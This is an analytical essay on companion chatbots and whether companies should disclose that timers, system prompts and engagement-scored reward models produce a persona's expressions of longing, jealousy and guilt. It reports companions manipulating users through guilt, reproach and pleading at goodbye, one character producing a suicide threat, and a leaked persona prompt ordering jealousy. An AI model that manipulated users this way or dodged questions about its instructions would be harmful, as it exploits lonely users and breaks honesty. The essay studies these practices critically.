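# Should companion AIs tell users how company policy shapes the affection they express?

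## How a companion's affection is produced and what could be disclosed about it

A companion AI is a chatbot product that people use for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The user talks by text or voice to a persona, a named character with a personality, a history and a manner of speaking, which replies much as a friend or lover might. The replies are generated by a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) finds that these products share three features: they simulate empathy, have human traits such as names and backstories, and adapt to the individual user.

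People confided in chatbots long before today's companion apps. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces the pattern to ELIZA, a 1966 program that people confided in even though it turned their own sentences back on them as questions. Microsoft launched the companion XiaoIce in China in 2014, and the American app Replika followed in 2017. Character.AI, where users design characters for one another, opened to the public in 2022. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with AI partners for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and several had fallen for a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude rather than a specialised companion.

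Estimates of how many people use companion AIs depend on what counts as use. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adult internet users, but this includes anyone who had recently used a chatbot for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 9% of that group had used one for romantic chat. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), which asked about the apps themselves, found that 35% of American adults had tried one and 8% used them frequently. Use is more common among younger adults. By the Center's broad measure, 36% of internet users under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 and over.

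### How continued use earns money

Most companion apps are free to start and earn money in ways that depend on users coming back. A subscription brings in money only until the user cancels. Replika reserves romantic-partner status and "unblurred messages and photos" for subscribers, so a free user can receive an intimate message and have to pay to read it. When an app limits free messages, the allowance runs out in the middle of a conversation, and the offer to pay appears when the user most wants to continue.

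According to figures Rijo cites, fewer than 5% of users subscribe, and advertising has to make up some of the difference. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart* and found that one, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so each return visit brings in revenue by itself. All five apps also sell a virtual currency. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a Replika character's mood depends partly on how often the user talks to it and how many gifts or coins the user gives it. Users who never pay or see an advertisement still supply data through their conversations, and Browning (2026) argues in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that companies' need for this data gives them another reason to prolong chats.

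Companies therefore watch retention, the share of new users still using the app after a day, a week or a month. Zhu, who co-founded a companion studio, reports in *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* that about 60% of its users came back after one day and 25% after seven, compared with mobile app benchmarks of roughly 26% and 11–13%. High retention is not in itself a sign of harm, since people also return to things that do them good. Muldoon and Parke accept this, but object when a company deepens attachment at the expense of the user's wellbeing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a more specific incentive for apps that earn money from engagement, which is to make their characters seem to need looking after. Below, "retention behaviour" means anything a companion says or does that tends to keep the user talking, returning or paying, from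 asking a friendly question to pleading when the user says goodbye, as some apps do.

### The layers behind an affectionate message

A companion's affection begins with general training, in which a developer trains a model on an enormous amount of human writing. In that writing, people who have been apart say that they missed each other, so a model can produce "I missed you" without anyone having asked for affection. The developer is not always the company whose name is on the app. In a 2024 statement that Willison quotes, Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other firms' models alongside its own and put more of its resources into the training that follows.

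That later training is where commercial aims can enter the model's habits, and Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described the method openly for the companion app Chai. They took an existing model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. Then they built a second model, a reward model, to estimate how engaging a given reply was. Nobody had to grade replies by hand, because the users' behaviour supplied the grades. In the simplest version a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything at all after it, and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several candidate replies $r^1, \dots, r^N$ (four, in one set-up), the reward model gave each a score $R$, and the app sent the winner:

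$$r = \arg\max_{r \in \{r^1, \dots, r^N\}} R(r)$$

In live tests, adding the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% compared with the same chatbot without it. The procedure does not refer to love or loneliness. But if expressing longing makes users more likely to reply, drafts that express it will be selected, even if no engineer has noticed.

The 2023 model is long obsolete, but its aim predated it and was more than a passing experiment. Microsoft had already tuned XiaoIce for the expected number of conversational turns per session, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). In *Strategic Round II*, Chai Research credits the reward model with "a huge boost" in the share of users still active after thirty days. Under this kind of training, Chai's model reportedly began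 ending every message with a question. That report comes from VoiceRank, a site that summarised a sponsored podcast with the company's founder, so it deserves only moderate weight, though the behaviour is what one would expect from a system that scores replies by whether the user responds.

Training shapes how a companion tends to behave. The company can also instruct it to express a particular feeling through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that users normally never see. xAI, for example, instructed its companion Ani to be jealous. The companion is also given a description of its character, sometimes written by the company and sometimes by another user. Character.AI had more than 18 million user-made characters by Rijo's count. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study began a romance with a character who seemed to be a gentleman. She had chosen him without knowing the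 book he came from, in which he has a mental illness. He became possessive, and when she tried to leave, the chatbot produced a suicide threat.

Users can add their own instructions. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sibling and mentor as options, each of which "sets the tone" of the chats. All except friend require a subscription. Kindroid lets users write the companion's personality, backstory and key memories. But only 28% of the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality, so the rest mostly get the defaults.

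The app makes the result personal by storing details from earlier chats and giving some of them to the model along with the new message, so the character can bring up a remark from last week. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said this made it feel as though her companion had "genuinely remembered" what she told him.

Unprompted messages require a further layer, a timer or rule that triggers them, because a language model does nothing between conversations and produces text only when other software calls on it. In the settings published by WaifuStack, a small developer, a character may reach out after eight hours of silence, or after four if the user's "affinity" score is high, but never between midnight and seven in the morning. Large companies have such rules too. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* relays a Business Insider report on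 internal guidelines for a Meta project, which list improved "re-engagement and user retention" as an aim. The Decoder adds that under those rules a bot may send one follow-up to a user who has written at least five messages within 14 days. Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications* describes the same kind of message as "just a check-in to see how you're feeling". Users can switch notifications on or off, but Rauh and colleagues found apps that turn them on by default, and two, Linky and Paradot, that give users virtual currency for enabling them.

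### One message, traced

In an invented example, Dana subscribes to a companion app, has set the relationship to "romantic partner", and talks most evenings to Leo, a character that another user described as "devoted, a little insecure". One day she is busy, and at seven in the evening her phone shows a message from Leo, "I missed you, where were you?" Real users get very similar messages. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study who reopened Replika after several years read "I've missed you". Another was visiting her boyfriend when she got phone notifications from her companion asking where she was.

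Suppose that Dana's app works as follows, with each part modelled on practices that companies or developers have described.

| Part of the message | What produced it | Whose choice it was |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives at all | A timer that fires after eight hours of silence | The company ordered it |
| It sounds like a lover | The "romantic partner" setting | Dana requested it, from a menu the company wrote and charges for |
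| "I missed you" | A line in the system prompt telling the model to express longing after an absence | The company ordered it |
| It ends in a question | A reward model that scored this draft above three others | The company rewarded it, without asking for questions as such |
| The faint reproach in "where were you?" | The word "insecure" in Leo's description, combined with habits of phrase from millions of stories | Nobody chose it |

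A company that compares versions of its chatbot and keeps whichever one retains the most users has adopted everything in that version, including the reproach, even if no employee ever read the sentence. This makes "nobody chose it" a weaker excuse than it sounds. But keeping a version because it retains users is still different from writing "make her feel guilty" into a prompt, and an honest account of the message would have to distinguish the two.

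Dana can't tell any of this from the message's wording. She could have received the same six words if the system prompt had contained nothing about longing and she had typed "be clingy" into her settings herself. Professional auditors face a similar problem. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances in which the five apps presented a character as human-like. They attributed 67 to interface design and 84 to text or images from the model, and could not separate the two in the remaining 20. Even a firm attribution to the model doesn't show whether a prompt, a reward or the user's own request led the model to produce that output.

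### What a company could tell Dana

Three kinds of disclosure come up in debates about companion AIs, and people often run them together.

- **Identity disclosure** tells the user that they are talking to an AI and not to a person: "Leo is an AI."
- **Nature disclosure** tells the user what the AI is supposed to lack, such as feelings or consciousness: "Leo has no feelings and did not notice that you were away."
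- **Authorship disclosure** tells the user which expressed feelings the company set or rewarded, and for what purpose: "We programmed Leo to write after eight hours of silence and say he missed you, because that brings users back."

Dana may know that Leo is software and that software does not miss people, and still not know about the timer. Facts about identity and nature are general. They apply to every character on the app, and she could have learned them from a newspaper years ago. Facts about authorship vary from one app to the next and can change overnight with an update, and the evidence for them is in prompts, code and training records that the company keeps private. Dana also can't infer them from the general facts, because a program without feelings could equally have sent "No rush, enjoy your evening", or nothing. Her own settings may make the timer even harder to suspect, since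 she asked for a romantic partner and so has a decent reason to suppose that the longing is just what she requested.

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were in roughly this position. One man said of his companion, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", yet was deeply moved by her. Muldoon and Parke explain such reactions with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person consciously believes. Another participant did suspect the company. She said her companion's unprompted messages might "partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but then explained them by her companion's fear of being ignored and wish to feel alive. She had no way to tell how much of the behaviour the commercial motive accounted for. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 27% of companion users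 said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, a similar suspicion that attributes the motive to the chatbot instead of the company.

Some of these people might not thank a company for the details. Many users want to be immersed in the relationship or the story, and they can be while knowing that the companion is artificial. The woman who suspected a nudge had once felt lonely on a journey and sent her companion a photo of the place. He told her about a good restaurant nearby and, when she later asked how he knew of it, claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew that he had made it up, and "truly felt that I was no longer lonely in that moment". A note under that message about the company's retention targets would have been accurate, but it might have spoiled the evening. If companies never include such notes, though, Dana may apologise to Leo, cut short a dinner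 with friends or renew her subscription in response to a longing that a company scheduled for that purpose. Whether she is owed the explanation, and whether it should come from Leo or from the app around him, depends on how honest a fiction can be about itself when a company both helps write it and sells it.

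## Philosophical arguments on whether scripted affection deceives

Leo's message to Dana, "I missed you, where were you?", might wrong her in several ways, and people who argue about companion AIs often have different ones in mind. "I missed you" is false if nobody missed her. The message also leaves out that a company timed it to bring her back. And it may make her feel guilty enough to cut a dinner short, even when she remembers how the timer works.

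False statements and misleading omissions both deceive, because they leave a person with a false belief or take advantage of one she already has. Using guilt to influence someone who knows all the facts is manipulation, which means getting a person to act by pressing on a feeling or a weakness instead of giving her a reason. Telling the truth is an obvious remedy for deception, but it is much less clear that it helps with manipulation, which needs no false belief.

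### Feelings the character does not have

Philosophers began debating this before chatbots could converse well. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) objected to plans to comfort lonely old people with robot pets such as Sony's AIBO, which Sony's promotional material falsely called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". But his main argument would apply even if Sony had not made this claim. He thinks that people can love a robot pet only if they believe it loves them back, so an owner who knows it is a machine and loves it anyway must hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. He argues that people have a duty to themselves, though perhaps a weak one, to see the world as it is, and that manufacturers wrong their customers if they intend or foresee that those customers will make this mistake.

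If Sparrow is right, telling Dana about the timer would hardly help, because the fault lies in the attachment itself and is the same whether the companion is gentle or grasping. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, notes that this creates a difficulty for a design principle that forbids deceptive robots that exploit vulnerable users. On Sparrow's view, every companion robot breaks that principle, so designers can't use it to decide which features to leave out.

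In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person may treat the caring as genuine for ethical purposes, since behaviour is also the best evidence people have about one another. His claim is about evidence and leaves open what goes on inside the machine. On this view, "I missed you" is not deceptive merely because a machine produced it. But a robot's affection is not evidence that it cares if its other behaviour contradicts that affection, just as painted-on eyes are not evidence that it can see.

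Much depends on the word "consistently". The same language model will express longing, boredom or contempt depending on a line in its system prompt, and this is a reason to trust its expressions less than a friend's. Dana sees only the version that expresses longing for her. Still, both philosophers are arguing about Leo's nature, and Dana could accept either view without learning anything about who set his behaviour.

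### Concealing what the affection is for

Danaher distinguishes robots that seem to have a capacity they lack from robots that hide one they have, such as a robot that looks away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He considers hiding a capacity much more serious, and he suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love through letters she believes are Christian's, but Cyrano wrote them. Dana is in a similar position if she thinks Leo's longing comes from his character or her own settings when a company ordered it. Danaher writes about robots with bodies, but a tender text message can hide a commercial function just as well.

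Put as an argument, the case for disclosure runs:

1. A user who reads "I missed you" takes it to come from the character or from settings she chose.
2. The company ordered or rewarded the message because it brings users back, and has not told her.
3. She would respond differently if she knew.
4. To profit from a false impression that one could easily correct is to deceive.

So affection set for profit deceives unless the company discloses its purpose.

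Danaher also gives a reason to think this is worse than ordinary commercial reticence. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, in which people owe each other loyalty. Betrayal typically involves a third party whose interests the betrayer secretly serves. Companies sell companions as friends and partners, so Danaher would hold the companions to the loyalty that friends owe. The manufacturer is a third party to that relationship and can't excuse a deception on the grounds that it benefited.

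Defenders of the companies can answer that everybody knows companies make apps to earn money, and that nobody expects novelists to disclose that they end chapters on cliffhangers to sell the next volume. But a reader can recognize a cliffhanger and its pull, whereas a companion's message at seven in the evening looks like any other message from someone who cares. Dana can know that the company wants her business without knowing which of Leo's feelings it arranged.

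The more damaging objection is that "for profit" covers too much. The company also profits from the warm tone that Dana asked for and enjoys, and it would be strange to call that a deception. Danaher is mainly concerned with concealment that works against the user's interests. The argument that silence deceives is therefore most convincing when limited to cases where the hidden purpose bears on a real decision the user faces and the company wants her to decide against her own interests. A reproach as Dana tries to leave is such a case, but a cheerful check-in that she can ignore barely qualifies.

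A companion AI may reproach a user because a reward model scored such replies highly, without anyone at the company having decided on it. Danaher defines robotic deception as a signal that breaches the expectations normally attached to it and serves an ulterior end of the robot or of someone behind it. A model that scores replies by whether users respond has such an end built in. People can also form false beliefs without anyone intending it, as when a shop leaves an old price in its window. Once the shopkeeper notices, leaving the price there is a choice, and so is leaving the reproach in place once the company has read its transcripts.

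Danaher admits the irony that the charge of betrayal works only if Dana's relationship with Leo is real enough to betray. A sceptic who thinks Leo is nothing but software can't make that charge, but can still ask the company itself for another kind of loyalty Danaher mentions, the kind that lawyers and trustees owe by law.

### The defence from make-believe

The best answer to the charge of deception is that Dana never believed Leo. The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), treats novels, plays and films as relatives of children's games. When children agree that tree stumps are bears, they use the stumps as props, and their agreement makes it true in the game that there is a bear wherever there is a stump. A novel is also a prop, because its text directs readers to imagine certain things, which are then true in the story. Readers imagine these things without believing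 them.

In Walton's best-known example, Charles sits in a cinema while green slime advances on him from the screen. He is tense and his heart pounds, but he doesn't believe he is in danger. Walton calls this state quasi-fear. Stock (2006) explains in *Thoughts on the 'Paradox' of Fiction* that, on this view, such a state may feel very like the emotion it resembles, but the person only imagines that it is genuine.

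Several philosophers have carried the theory over to chatbots. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe talking to them as an elaborate pretence in which the user gives the program a life of its own. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, only a meaning within the fiction. If so, "I missed you" can't be a lie, because it isn't even a statement. The defence then goes:

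1. Deception requires a false belief.
2. People who play a game of make-believe imagine what the game prescribes and do not believe it.
3. Users who know that their companion is an AI are playing such a game.

So its declarations of love deceive them no more than a novel would.

Users often describe themselves in these terms. Voinea, Register and colleagues quote several in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance books "even though you know it's not true". Another person, who had used a chatbot that imitated a dead man, "just wanted to pretend it was really him". These accounts challenge Sparrow's claim that attachment needs a hidden false belief. A reader can cry over Anna Karenina without secretly thinking she existed. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophical work about fiction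 to defend the owners of robot pets against the charge of sentimentality.

In another argument, Sparrow imagines a family that connects a bedridden grandparent to a virtual world of parties and skiing trips. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparent knew the world was virtual and preferred it. He may well be right, but their objection would then be to how the grandparent is living rather than to deception.

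Another problem for the make-believe view is how far a companion resembles a novel. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, grant that the comparison offers insights but argue that it doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots are fictional characters but list ways they differ from novels. A novel ends and has the same text for every reader, while a chatbot answers one person about her actual life, at any hour, in a window that looks like the one where her real friends write to her. A chatbot's maker can also watch what happens and change it, which a novel's author can't do once the book is in the reader's hands. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and presume that companies' commercial incentives explain the leaks.

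Charles stays in his seat, but Dana leaves the restaurant. Stories also lead people to do real things, such as staying up until three to finish one, but they do so because they are enjoying the story. Dana goes home because she feels she is letting somebody down, and outside the story there may be nobody to let down. Neuroscience News, reporting on Roberts's work, points out that people don't worry about their chatbots being lonely between conversations, as one would expect if it is all pretence. "I missed you, where were you?" invites that worry. A user who acts on it has, at least for the moment, stopped treating Leo purely as a character.

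Even a user who never slips in this way can hold a false belief about the app. Dana mistakenly believes that Leo's longing follows from the "romantic partner" setting she picked, and this belief is not part of the story she is imagining. Make-believe is a good answer to the complaint that "I missed you" is a lie, but it does not excuse the company's silence about why she received that message.

### What consent to the story covers

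The silence might still be acceptable if Dana agreed to whatever came with the fiction when she chose it. As Sedivy describes Walton's view, props determine what is fictional regardless of what anyone chooses to imagine. If children are playing a game in which stumps are bears, a stump in the thicket counts as a bear even if none of them has noticed it. (Semeijn (2023) examines a stricter version, on which the players must share a belief about a prop before it counts.) By Walton's rule, Leo can turn out to be jealous even though Dana never asked for it. She wanted some surprises, and she has no more reason to complain about this one than a child who comes across a bear in the game.

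Suppose children playing in a wood agree to pretend that tree stumps are bears, but the owner put one of the stumps there so that frightened children would run towards his ice-cream stand. The children didn't agree to be steered this way, and they couldn't have discovered the owner's purpose by playing more attentively, because it isn't part of the game.

Dana's consent to a jealous or wounded Leo has the same limit. She needs to know that the company, and not only the story or her own settings, may produce his jealousy or hurt, though she doesn't need to read the system prompt any more than a reader needs the author's notes. She also needs to know whether the company produces these feelings when she is making a real decision, such as whether to log off, go out or cancel, and that the company gains if she stays. A user of xAI's Ani who has heard that the company wrote jealousy into the prompt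 still doesn't know whether it is there for the drama or to keep her subscribed.

Leo might sulk now and then because his description calls him insecure, or he might sulk whenever Dana opens the cancellation page. Someone who knowingly picks a jealous boyfriend has consented to the first kind of sulking. Voinea and colleagues discuss Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to be "dominant, possessive, and protective". It would be odd to say that a possessive reply wronged her, but a request like hers doesn't cover sulking at the cancellation page. Consent also doesn't last indefinitely, since an update can give Dana a different Leo from the one she agreed to.

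Disclosure can discourage users from taking part in the fiction. Simpson writes in *Participation and Immersion in Walton and Calvino* that, according to Walton, works discourage participation when they draw attention to their own fictionality. A note under every message would draw attention to it constantly. A clear explanation before the story starts, and again when the company changes something important, would do this much less, just as a theatre programme names the playwright without interrupting the play.

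### The actor, the paid host and the hidden advertisement

People on each side compare scripted affection to older trades. An actor who says "I love you" on stage lies to no one, even though somebody else wrote the line and the theatre sells tickets. Leo's endearments resemble the actor's line, but they lack the conditions that make acting innocent. A theatre audience knows there is a script and can find out who wrote it. The love scene ends with the play, and the actor doesn't call people at home to ask why they missed a performance. Theatres also don't usually rewrite each line based on what kept a particular spectator from leaving.

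A companion AI's affection resembles that of a paid host, such as a flight attendant. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings to produce a display that an employer sells. Delta Air Lines trained its attendants to treat passengers as guests in the attendants' own living rooms. Some of this was surface acting, such as putting on a smile, and some was deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel what the job requires. The airline set the affection and profited from it, much as a companion company does, but few passengers would say that it deceived them, because they could see the uniform and knew that the attendant was paid to be kind.

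Passengers can tell from a flight attendant's uniform that her friendliness is part of her job, so the comparison helps the companies less than it seems to. Leo's messages carry no such sign, and a subscription shows only that Dana pays for a companion, not that the company has a rule about when he should be hurt. Hochschild worried chiefly about what the work did to the worker, who could lose touch with what she really felt. If Leo feels nothing, that worry disappears, but the customer also loses a protection. A human host may take pity on a lonely regular and tell him to go home, or refuse to use a line that makes her ashamed, whereas a timer can do neither. Muldoon and Parke describe companion products as turning intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design, and these products have no worker who could refuse to carry out the company's instructions.

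Another comparison is with a friend who recommends a mattress while secretly earning a commission. Her advice may be sound, but listeners would weigh it differently if they knew about the money, which is why people expect advertisers to identify themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Intimacy on Autopilot* similarly lists, among users' rights, knowing whether a companion is "trying to sell them something". Of the three comparisons, this one best captures the problem with the company's silence. But an advertisement promotes something other than itself, while affection is what Dana pays for, so it is hard to say where the product stops and the promotion begins. The mattress recommendation also has one sponsor, while several parties, including Dana, shape Leo's message. And a listener who learns of the commission can discount the advice, but it isn't obvious that anyone can discount a pang of guilt.

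### Honest answers, and who owes them

Under a more modest demand, the persona may stay in character as long as it answers sincere questions truthfully. What it says within the story is part of a game, but a user who asks a sincere question has stepped outside the game, and a false answer would be an ordinary lie. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) include a version of this demand among their proposals in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, asking that companions truthfully answer questions about their nature and limitations.

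It is hard to tell from the words alone whether a question is sincere, since characters in love stories often ask "Do you really love me?" too. The woman who asked her companion how he knew a restaurant may or may not have been asking in earnest, and his invented answer comforted her. Telling the truth to a user who wanted the story spoils a moment, whereas continuing the story for a user who wanted the truth may lead them to spend money or change their plans. Companions therefore have reason to lean towards the truth when a question bears on money or plans, and towards the story otherwise.

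The duty also doesn't help a user who never asks. Dana can't ask about a timer she doesn't suspect exists. If she asked more generally whether Leo was trying to keep her on the app, he might answer that he is only an AI and can't want anything. Danaher, following the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, would call that paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. Leo's answer would pass as honest about his nature but wouldn't reveal what the company had set.

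Mallory's view raises a deeper puzzle, because if a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, then neither does an honest answer. Mallory responds by treating chatbots somewhat like scientific instruments, from which people can learn about the world although nobody is speaking. People who rely on a thermometer expect the manufacturer to calibrate it. On this view, a duty to answer truthfully likewise becomes the company's duty to make sure that the answers are right.

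Many would place the whole duty to disclose on the company. To owe someone an explanation, one has to know the facts, be able to act on them and be answerable for failing to. Leo, the companion AI, doesn't meet any of these conditions in any clear sense. The company wrote or rewarded the behaviour, can watch its effects, earns the revenue and can change the behaviour at any time. So the company must disclose in its own voice, and Leo can stay in character.

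Voinea and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harm, holding people responsible for harms that a reasonably prudent person would foresee and could take steps to prevent. Novelists have little control over a book once it is published, while game developers can monitor how players behave and issue updates. AI companies have less control over each story's content than game developers do, but they can monitor individual conversations and intervene quickly, as Replika did when it cut back erotic role-play after its chatbots had sexually harassed users.

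Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, suggests financial liability for companies that intentionally or negligently mislead users about whether an AI is conscious. He imagines Sam, who loses his job and can no longer afford the steep subscription for Joy, a companion so sophisticated that he wonders whether she is conscious. Joy reacts with apparent terror and tells him that deletion would be death. If she feels nothing, any sacrifice Sam makes for her rests on an illusion, and under Schwitzgebel's proposal a company that misled him would be liable for the excess costs. Companies have an obvious temptation to profit from such attachment. When Sony moved AIBO to a subscription, Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future* raised the question of whether the price would reflect the cost of the servers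 or what a household would pay to keep its robot "alive".

Placing the duty on the company seems right, but it doesn't settle where Dana should find the explanation. A company could be candid on a help page and still profit from the opposite impression in the chat. A general disclaimer isn't enough either. Character.AI has put a notice in the box where users type, warning that "everything Characters say is made up". Taken literally, that warning also applies to a character's honest explanation of the timer, even when Dana sincerely asks about it. An answer from outside the story therefore has to look different from the story and carry the company's name.

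Disclosure about who set a behaviour has one advantage over disclosure about feelings, which is that establishing that a company set a timer for eight hours requires no theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel wants companies to train non-conscious models to deny having feelings. Such a denial is as scripted as the affection, so Dana can't treat it as independent evidence, and it is only as reliable as the company's judgement about consciousness. In *Emotional Alignment*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) ask how designers should proceed when experts disagree about whether a system is sentient.

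### When knowing does not help

Critics of disclosure think that all this attention to telling the truth misses the main problem. Their argument is:

1. Disclosure protects people only if knowing the cause of a feeling helps them to resist it.
2. Some retention behaviour works through automatic reactions, such as guilt at leaving someone who seems sad, which knowledge does not switch off.
3. It is wrong to use such reactions against a person's interests, whether or not one announces it.

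So companies should remove the behaviour instead of explaining it.

The second premise also draws support from a defence of human-like robots. Danaher describes the work of Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who reject the charge that such robots deceive people. They argue that emotional cues set off immediate reactions that bypass any reasoning about what the robot really feels, and hence "applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs". To the extent that this argument answers the charge of deception, it makes the charge of manipulation more worrying, because correcting people's beliefs may leave their reactions unchanged.

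*AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet from the 1990s, and a later phone game called Horse Prince, which repeatedly prompted users for attention by making them feel obligated. A child could know that the pet was a gadget and still feel bad about neglecting it. By 2002, Sparrow was writing about robot animals programmed to sulk if their owners gave them too little attention.

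Frei and Sparzynski defend companion apps. They argue that people keep attributing emotions to a machine even when they know it is one, and that this knowledge may even increase trust and confiding, particularly among socially anxious users. They would add a duty of loyalty for providers and suggest that legislators restrict excessive prompts to engage and unpredictably timed rewards. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) goes further and proposes regulating companions with the tools governments use for drugs and medical devices, which include warning labels among other remedies.

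But the disclosure that Frei and Sparzynski find too weak is the bare "I am not human", and the fuller one they recommend adds that companions lack consciousness and cannot feel emotions. Dana already knew those things, so it is no surprise if hearing them again changes little. Being told "we send this message because it brings people back" would give her new information and a reason to be annoyed with the company. This could be useful even if she still felt guilty, because she might finish her dinner or switch off the notifications once she knew that the company meant her to feel that way. Experiments would have to show whether people actually do this, and anyone who argues that disclosure is too weak is assuming an answer.

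A general ban on difficult emotions would also overrule some users for their own good, because some people want a jealous lover in their story, just as others want a murderer in theirs. Frei and Sparzynski themselves ask lawmakers to leave room for a meaningful experience. The case for removal is strongest for guilt or distress that a company directs at a user's decision to leave, rest or stop paying. Hardly anyone would knowingly ask for that, so removing it would take away little that users chose.

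Schwitzgebel's own remedy also concerns design. Under his Emotional Alignment Design Policy, companies should build systems that invite emotional responses appropriate to the systems' real moral standing. If Leo has no interests of his own, a design that makes Dana feel she has abandoned him breaks this policy, however many notices she sees. Schwitzgebel and Sebo ask when to correct such a mismatch by changing people's perceptions and when to change the AI instead, which is close to the choice between disclosing a behaviour and removing it.

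Prohibition and disclosure overlap as remedies. To forbid guilt that a company set while allowing jealousy that a user requested, a regulator has to find out who chose each emotion. The evidence is in the company's prompts and training records, so a ban requires disclosure to the regulator, even if not to users.

### The facts on which the positions turn

Much of the disagreement would shrink if people knew the answers to some factual questions.

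- **How much of a companion's jealousy and guilt do companies order or reward?** If nearly all of it comes from users' requests and the habits of fiction, there is little hidden purpose to disclose.
- **Do users already know which behaviour the company set?** If most of them do, its silence misleads few people, and telling them would change little.
- **Do users treat the companion as fiction when they decide whether to leave, pay or change their plans?** The defence from make-believe needs them to do so at those moments, and not only when an interviewer asks what they believe.
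- **Does learning the company's purpose change what people do, or only what they think?** A change in behaviour would favour disclosure. If they feel the same pull and act on it just as often, the case for removal is much stronger.
- **How much immersion does an explanation cost, and does the cost depend on where it appears?** Reminders inside the conversation might spoil the story or hurt some users, while a notice outside it might go unread.
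- **Can a model recognise a sincere question and give an accurate answer about its own instructions and training?** If it can't, the company has to supply the answer some other way.

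## What company documents say about designed affection

Companies' own documents should show whether they order a companion's jealousy and guilt or only fail to prevent them, but few of those documents are public. One persona's hidden instructions have leaked, companion apps publish help pages and customer notices, three large AI developers have published rules for how their models should behave, and one companion company had to file its contracts with a bankruptcy court.

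Some company documents are more trustworthy than others. A company has the most reason to be frank when it instructs a model, because the model will act on the instructions, and the least when it describes the product to a subscriber it hopes to keep. Executives can be punished for lying in court filings, so the filings are good evidence about money and ownership, but they rarely deal with feelings.

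### The instructions behind Ani

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced the animated companion Ani in its Grok app on 14 July 2025, according to a third-party reference page, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*. About five weeks later, Grok's own website was exposing the system prompts for its personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* lists Ani among them, along with a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The earliest press coverage collected in OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* dates from 18 August.

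A full copy, posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, begins with a character profile. Ani is 22, grew up in a forgettable town with a dog called Dominus, and is secretly a bit of a nerd. Under the heading "Interaction", she is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. She expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and shouts expletives when jealous. Other instructions bar her from behaving like an assistant or asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic, because asking "feels unnatural".

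At least one company has explicitly instructed a companion AI to be jealous. Ani's prompt includes no reason for the jealousy, and no mention of subscriptions, retention, or what Ani should do when a user wants to leave. The conspiracy theorist's prompt is a little clearer about its aim, with the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate". Even a user who read Ani's entire prompt would learn only that the company specified the jealousy, not why, which is half of an authorship disclosure.

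Six of the prompt's headings include the words "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED". The words apply to her jealousy, but also to her dress, her dance moves and whether music is playing. xAI therefore more likely meant to stop the model from reciting its instructions while flirting than to conceal the jealousy. Taken literally, the words allow her to answer a user who asks, but the prompt includes no instruction to answer truthfully. Whatever xAI intended, users who didn't suspect that she had been told to act jealous were the least likely to ask about it and find out.

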